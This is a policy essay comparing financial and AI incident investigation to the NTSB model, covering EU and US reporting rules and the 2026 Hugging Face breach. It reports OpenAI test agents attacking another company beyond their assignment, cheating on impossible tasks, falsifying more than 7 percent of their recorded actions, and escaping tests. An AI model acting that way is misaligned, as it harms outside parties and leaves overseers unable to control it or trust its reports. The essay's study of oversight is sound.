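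The best reply is that air investigators also have to decide how far to extend an inquiry. The NTSB's investigation of Flight 405 expanded from ice on one plane's wings to the procedures of an entire industry. If the board investigated only systemic dangers, as Stanton proposed, it would lack practice and miss early warnings. Architzel wanted the agency to study smaller market events before they grew into larger ones.

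### Runs, secrets and lawsuits

The board's own statements could start a bank run, a danger Lo did not discuss. Depositors who read that their bank resembles one that has just failed may withdraw their money and bring it down, whereas a report on a plane crash does not make similar planes crash. Silicon Valley Bank's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits after it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities and sought new capital.

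Silence has risks too. Lo argued that people rely more on rumors and fears when markets lack information. The board could delay a report or leave out details that identified weak firms. It would face a harder choice in its public briefings, because it would hold confidential data on banks that were still open. Lo wanted officials to speak truthfully "no matter how bad the news", but a truthful answer about a weak bank could make it fail.

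Lo himself was concerned about trade secrecy. Hedge funds rarely patent their strategies, so they rely on secrecy to protect them. He warned that if the government forced funds to reveal their methods, the most inventive ones would close or move abroad. As a compromise, regulators could collect data from prime brokers, the few firms that lend to most hedge funds and handle their trades. Each fund would have the same anonymous code at every broker, so that regulators could add up its borrowing without knowing its name. This would protect the funds during routine monitoring, but in an emergency officials would need to know which fund was in trouble. Secrecy matters less in an investigation after a collapse, when the failed fund's strategy has usually lost much of its value.

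Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman raised the objection about candor in *Preventing Crashes*. Berman was a former NTSB investigator. They described how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reused old software in August 2012, sent out millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost $460 million. They argued that firms see enforcement as punishment and cooperate as little as they can. They proposed an independent investigation with no disciplinary consequences, which is close to what Lo proposed.

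That remedy suits an accident like Knight's better than a case that may involve fraud. After JPMorgan's traders hid losses, Levin left open whether the Senate's findings would go to the Justice Department, the Los Angeles Times (2013) reported. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation investigated its leaders and sued 17 of them, according to a March 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. Even if the law kept a board's report out of court, as it does for the NTSB, people at a failed firm could still face prosecution or lawsuits.

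Financial investigators do have the advantage that traders leave extensive records. British rules required banks to record phone calls about trading, and the Senate subcommittee used recordings and messages to reconstruct what the four absent employees had done. In one recorded call, two of them spoke openly about how they were pricing the portfolio. A board with such evidence would depend less on what witnesses chose to tell it.

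### Markets that adapt, and experts who cost too much

Traders look for ways around new rules, whereas ice forms the same way after airlines learn to remove it. Lo called securities law a "fossil record" of financiers' inventiveness. Stanton went further and proposed a law that risk moves to wherever government is least able to deal with it. About 20 years earlier, he had warned Congress that stricter rules for savings and loan associations would push mortgages to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies with weaker capital standards. By his account, the rules had that effect.

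Lo's answer was to write rules that adapt. For example, a type of privately traded contract would have to move to an organized exchange once its market passed a set size, such as 5 percent of the dollar volume of all organized futures markets. Such a rule would cover contracts not yet invented. A board could help by following the same weakness, such as heavy short-term borrowing, from one kind of firm to another. In *A new approach to financial regulation*, Levin and Lo (2015) described how governments tighten rules after a crisis, then forget its lessons and weaken the rules once markets recover. The board's archive might also slow that forgetting.

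Lo told Solman that almost nobody gains from a plane crash, but some people profit from a financial disaster and would prefer that nobody looked into it. Regulators who were too lenient also have a reason to avoid an inquiry. A board with its own power to open cases and demand documents could overcome some of this resistance, but Congress would first have to create it over the same objections.

Lo himself pointed out that experts in forensic accounting, financial engineering and securities law earn far more on Wall Street than in government, and he thought it unrealistic to rely on "altruism alone" to recruit them. He argued that the board would save more than it cost, which is a reason for Congress to pay higher salaries but does not make Congress likely to do so.

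A financial board could borrow specialists from banks, as the NTSB does from manufacturers and airlines, but many would come from firms with a stake in the findings. Johnson raised a similar concern in 2012, when Dimon sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises large banks. He asked readers whether they would feel safer flying if an airline's chief executive sat on the NTSB. Lo's plan to recruit from universities as well as industry would reduce this conflict of interest, though academics may know less about how a particular bank's trading desk works.

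## What the model offers for investigating AI incidents

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does so. People who want the government to investigate such events usually model their proposals directly on the NTSB, as Lo did for finance. For example, Shneiderman (2023), in *Op/ed*, began his case for a National Algorithms Safety Board with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, to illustrate the danger of bad algorithms. Nothing suggests that Lo's proposal influenced these later ones, but some of its difficulties, such as trade secrets and fast-changing products, also arise with AI.

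### Reporting an incident and investigating it

After a company reports an incident to the authorities, someone still has to find out why it happened, often from evidence that only the company holds.

The European Union's AI Act leaves much of that work to the company. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must report a serious incident to a national authority within 15 days of learning of it, or sooner if someone has died. The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes until it has informed the authority. The authority can demand documents and sometimes source code, but it also enforces the Act, so the provider's answers could lead to a fine. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in November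 2025 to postpone them.

A separate part of the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. California also requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. But under its law, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an attack that damages only computers can fall outside that category.

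*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called for mandatory reports to an independent external body, alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public. Such a body could count incidents across industries and notice when the same fault recurred, but it would also need access to the AI system to explain the fault. A House bill from July 2026 would go further by requiring developers to preserve forensic records as well as report incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

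A reporting deadline is little use if the company does not know what its systems have done. In June 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, a government agency. Derek Johnson wrote in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026) that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until August. The Australian prime minister said OpenAI told his government on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. OpenAI had also not reported a breakout in the spring that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. The company promised to publish a framework for reporting such attacks, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

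### The outside review of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although this was not part of their assignment. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits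 for the analysis.

OpenAI set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. This excluded related incidents during training, which had begun by May, and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of them added by OpenAI. The questions did not cover the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the plans for preventing another, or how the behavior had arisen in training. METR had included that last question in a post on how outsiders could investigate such incidents, which it published the day before it reached the agreement.

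The team could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report noted.

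The NTSB, by contrast, decides how far an inquiry should go, and an airline that takes part cannot choose the investigation's dates or edit the report. The NTSB can also compel people to take part. After an American Airlines jet crossed a runway in front of a departing plane at New York's JFK airport in 2023, the crew would not give recorded interviews, so the NTSB issued subpoenas and gave the pilots seven days to respond, according to Walsh in *NTSB Subpoenas American Crew Involved in Near-Collision at JFK*.

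OpenAI went beyond its first offer of two days on site. It initially provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied many more, and METR estimated that the final set covered a bit over 90 percent of the relevant activity. METR called the exercise an excellent precedent.

But METR also acknowledged that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The NTSB does not face this pressure, because it will investigate an airline's next crash even if its last report offended the airline.

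The reviewers identified something like a contributing factor. The designers of the hacking test estimated that 30 to 40 percent of its tasks were impossible to complete in the prescribed way, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks looked widely for ways to cheat. Developers can respond by checking their tests for such tasks. The reviewers could not explain why training had produced agents that would attack another company to get a better score.

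In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the talk of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem. An inquiry that examines only the agents' reasoning risks the same mistake as a crash inquiry that stops at pilot error. OpenAI chose the test and was responsible for the systems it ran on, yet the terms kept METR from judging the safeguards.

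### Proposals for a federal investigator

In September 2026, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI responded to METR's report in a Guardian article, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quoted at length. They complained that the only people to examine the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They wanted a federal body, modeled on the NTSB, that could compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR.

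They also proposed limits to protect developers. The body would open an inquiry only on "clear triggers" and limit it to the incident in question, and the law would protect some confidential information. How far an inquiry could reach would depend on who decided where the incident began. Investigators with that power could have traced the Hugging Face case back to the training incidents in May, much as the NTSB went from investigating one icy takeoff to examining the procedures of a whole industry.

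Later that month Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. As Derek Johnson described it, the president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate approval, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers and digital forensic experts. It would investigate near misses and gaps in federal oversight as well as successful attacks, but would not assign fault or liability.

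The bill is narrower than its name suggests. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a hack of Hugging Face, a private company, would qualify, and the board would presumably not review a case in which a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice. The board would also coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce, whose department runs the government's center for testing AI models. If that center had tested a model and missed a danger, the board would face the conflict that led Congress to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation.

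Declining to assign liability would also protect developers less than a law like the one that keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. Without such a law, a victim's lawyer could try to use the AI board's findings against the developer.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) departs from the NTSB model by proposing that developers be required to make any security and safety changes a government agency recommends after an incident. The agency would have access to all the information needed to find the incident's root cause. Binding recommendations would prevent the kind of standoff the NTSB has had with the FAA over collision-warning equipment, but they would also make the agency a regulator. Its staff would have to judge their own earlier orders when a later incident showed that those orders had not worked, and companies would treat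 every interview as a possible first step toward an order against them.

### What evidence an AI investigator needs

To reconstruct what an agent did, investigators need a log of its instructions and actions, and its written reasoning if the developer keeps it. They need documentation of the system, including which version was running, how the developer had trained it and which safeguards were on. They also need records from the tools the agent used, such as a web browser or a code repository, to check the agent's log against. Other companies often hold those records, so the power to question only the developer would not be enough.

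The Hugging Face case shows why independent records matter. METR estimated that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in more than 7 percent of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out that agents had tampered with records and erased the traces.

Records also have to be kept long enough for investigators to examine them. In the JFK near-collision, both planes' cockpit recorders overwrote the relevant audio because they kept only two hours of sound. The NTSB has asked the FAA to require 25 hours. A law on AI incidents would likewise need to set a minimum time for keeping logs, and might also have to require developers to keep a working copy of the model.

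Unlike air investigators, AI investigators with a working copy of the model could rerun it thousands of times, changing one instruction or safeguard at a time, to see which conditions produce the behavior. METR wants outside experts to be able to do this and to analyze training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Finding a cause inside the AI model is harder. A laboratory can find a crack in an engine part, but nobody can reliably read a model's motives from its billions of internal numbers. A rerun may show that an impossible task makes cheating more likely, but not which part of the training taught the model to cheat.

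Investigators can still learn a good deal without that explanation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB established from the car's data that its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and that the software had repeatedly changed its classification of her. The board named the safety driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticized Uber's poor safety management. It reached these findings without having to explain how the software had arrived at each wrong classification.

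The volume of evidence is another problem. Many of the Hugging Face transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so METR's team had AI agents read them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several errors and found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies from Sol but was not confident that it would have caught them. The NTSB faces a similar difficulty when manufacturers help investigate their own planes. A board could reduce this problem by checking the work with another developer's models and by taking longer than six days.

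Publishing details of an incident creates risks. OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training that competitors could have used. A full account of a successful attack might also help someone repeat it. A board that stored such material would attract thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

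Some AI incidents are crimes in which a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. The NTSB gives up the lead to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, decides that a plane crash may have been an intentional crime. An AI board could follow the same rule. But its investigators might need weeks to learn whether a person had directed an AI agent, and by then they might already have promised witnesses that the inquiry would not assign blame.

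### Boards for chemical plants and computer security

Congress applied the NTSB model outside transport in 1990, when it created the Chemical Safety Board to find the causes of industrial chemical accidents. The board has no power to regulate or fine, and it did not start work until 1998. From May 2020 it had only one member for more than a year, and it built up a backlog of investigations. In its fiscal 2026 budget, the Trump administration asked Congress to close the board, arguing that it duplicated work other agencies could do and recommended policies it had no authority to create or enforce. The NTSB also lacks that authority, and its supporters consider this a strength.

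The Cyber Safety Review Board had a weaker design. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022, under an order from President Biden, to review major computer security failures. Its members had other jobs in government or at technology companies, and it could not subpoena anyone. It still published a blunt report in 2024, which found that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into its email systems. Earlier that year, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs had examined the board's record at a hearing, published as *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

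In January 2025 the department dismissed all the members while they were reviewing Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. An administration could do this in a day because no statute protected the board. The Chemical Safety Board had a statute, but the statute could not guarantee enough members or money. Markey's bill would give an AI board a statutory basis and fixed terms, but the board would still need presidents willing to nominate members and Congresses willing to fund it.

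### The case against a new board

Existing agencies handle some AI failures. The NTSB investigates crashes of partly automated cars, and Homendy's *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* introduced its work on cars that had hit stationary vehicles while in hands-free mode. A medical regulator knows more about a hospital's software than a general AI board would, which is a good reason to leave such cases with those agencies. But Arnold and Llerena argued that no agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate an AI agent that escapes from a developer's test and breaks into another company. They would prevent duplication by giving one agency priority in each case.

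Officials with subpoena powers are also investigating the Hugging Face case. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a Senate subcommittee was investigating OpenAI's handling of it. California's attorney general opened an inquiry in September and later subpoenaed the company, as CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the subpoena came a day after reports of a wider Federal Trade Commission investigation. These inquiries may uncover facts that METR could not. But an attorney general is looking for violations of the law, which gives a company under investigation a strong reason to speak only through its lawyers. Neither the subcommittee nor the attorney general has a duty to publish a technical account that other developers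 could use.

A more serious objection is that subpoenas might discourage cooperation. OpenAI gave METR unredacted transcripts and answered its questions while still conducting its own investigation, but it might give a federal board with subpoenas only what the law required. The NTSB's experience suggests that a board can compel companies and still get their cooperation, because manufacturers want to be present when investigators discuss their products. An AI developer would want the same, provided that the board could proceed without it.

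AI also changes much faster than aircraft. A full NTSB investigation can take a year, by which time a developer may have replaced the model several times. Findings about one model's quirks would soon be outdated, but those about impossible tests, missing logs or slow notification would stay useful for longer. A board could also issue urgent recommendations before its final report, as the NTSB did within six weeks of the 2025 collision near Washington.

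There may be enough AI incidents to occupy a permanent staff. METR has documented 44 cases of misbehavior by leading developers' agents, including some in which agents escaped from tests, invented results or did things their users had not wanted. Most would not need a full investigation, just as most aviation accidents do not, but a board could compare them and look closely at the worst.

A board that investigates AI incidents would have to compete for investigators with companies that pay far more, as Lo's financial board would have. Private funding is one way to pay for skilled staff. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, some of it to investigate AI incidents. But private funding cannot make a company give investigators access.
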